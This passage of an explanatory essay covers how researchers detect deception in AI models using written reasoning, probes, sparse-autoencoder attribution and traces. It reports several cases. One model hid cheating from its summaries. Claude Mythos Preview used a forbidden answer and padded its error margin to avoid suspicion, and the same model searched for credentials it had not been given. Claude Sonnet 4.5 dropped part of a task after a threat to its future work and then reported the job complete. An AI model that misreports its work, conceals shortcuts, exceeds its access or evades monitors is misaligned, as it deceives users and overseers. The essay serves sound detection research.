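Researchers can label examples as deceptive when a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. For example, the news site Forkast reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.6 Sol often left its cheating out of summaries for users while calling it cheating in its reasoning. But a detector trained on these cases might learn only to recognize such statements, and would then fail when a model deceived without stating its intention. Written reasoning may also become less informative. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

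Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains one of the best examples so far. Researchers had told an early version of the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer without mentioning how it had found it, and widened its stated margin of error to look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

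Here the behaviour, the written reasoning and the activations all support the same conclusion. The activations also help to date the change from an honest mistake to a cover-up. Anthropic calls such cases rare and did not see this behaviour in the final version. In a September 2026 card, it reports that its monitoring of a later model, Mythos 5.1, found no long-horizon strategic deception. This is good news for users, but it leaves researchers with hardly any examples of the deception they most want to detect.

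Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. They argue that nobody can currently show that it does, and a company would want that evidence before withdrawing a model because the detector raised an alarm.

### Tracing bad answers to a feature

Probes look for signs that accompany deception, whereas Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for causes. Working at OpenAI, they studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave much more widely. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each containing one bad and one acceptable response from the model to the same prompt. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, they wanted to know how much less likely the model would have been to give an answer if that feature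 had been at its average level.

With around 2 million features, testing each one separately would have taken too long, so they used an approximation:

effect ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here, a is the model's activations, ā is their average over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient, g, measures how quickly the answer becomes less likely as the activations change. A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers subtracted each feature's score for the acceptable answers from its score for the bad ones, kept the 100 features with the largest differences, and tested them by strengthening or weakening them. Many of the 100 changed how often models misbehaved, and they did so more reliably than 100 features chosen for the largest difference in activity between a misaligned model and a normal one.

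The researchers repeated this with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it in a normal model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%. The feature was most active on long, heated political writing, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative".

This is good causal evidence, but it supports only a small part of a claim of deception. It shows that the feature helped to produce bad answers, but not that the model knew they were bad or expected anyone to believe them. Searching feature labels for incriminating words can also miss important causes. The strongest cause of these answers was a feature related to drama, which a search for features labelled "lying" would not have found.

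Changing a feature can also give misleading results. In one of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview, the model had been searching for login credentials that nobody had given it. Weakening a feature for unsafe code made the model stick to ordinary methods. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often recognized the danger and refused. So if an engineer strengthened a "concealment" unit and the missing fault appeared, the engineer could not infer that the unit normally promotes honesty.

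### From a clean pathway to an honest answer

Suppose the printout for the drill summary lists brevity and customer service but not concealment. The owner would like to conclude that the assistant was honest.

But the "brevity" unit may carry information about more than brevity, and the residual may hold what mattered. Many units could also produce concealment together without any one of them representing it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often makes a particular kind of attack, although no part of the program represents that attack. Each attack results from a general search for good moves. They doubt that language models work in just this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have its own mechanism.

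Deception can also develop over many steps, each of which looks ordinary. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a Spotify playlist and remove others. It added the songs, but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its eligibility for future work. It then marked the job complete and reported only the additions. A trace of that final message might show only an accurate account of the songs it had added. An engineer would have to connect the message to the original request and to the notice, which had arrived many steps earlier, to see what was wrong. The shop's assistant might likewise have left the fault out of its notes on the product file, and then summarized those notes faithfully.

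Finding no deception in many traces would be evidence against it, but only for situations like those the engineer had examined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its behavioural tests does not establish reliability across settings.

A defender of internal evidence can reply that it doesn't have to prove honesty to be useful. It only has to change the odds:

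odds of deception after a clean result = odds before × (share of deceptive cases that look clean ÷ share of honest cases that look clean)

The probe for false claims shows how much this can vary. Suppose one report in ten is deceptive, and treat the probe's false-alarm rates as if they applied to whole reports. At the strictest setting, the probe misses 81% of false reports, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of deception only from 10% to about 8%, while an alarm raises it to about 68%. At the loosest setting, the probe caught all 37 false reports. Even if its true miss rate were 8%, which a sample this small can't rule out, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability to about 1%. The setting therefore determines which result is informative, and a detector that is good for raising suspicion may be nearly useless for lowering it.

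These figures would apply to the drill only if the miss rate came from known deceptive omissions by the same assistant. The engineer would also need a small residual for this answer, labels she had tested on other requests, and a trace that went back to the moment the assistant omitted the fault.

Intervening on the assistant's expectations about the customer could provide stronger evidence than any reading of labels. Suppose the summary omits the fault whatever the assistant represents the customer as believing, but includes it once the shop lifts the three-sentence limit. If the same happens with kettles and heaters as well as drills, the owner has good reason to drop the accusation. She has good reason to press it if the assistant mentions faults only when it represents the customer as already knowing about them, even if no unit on the printout is called "deception".
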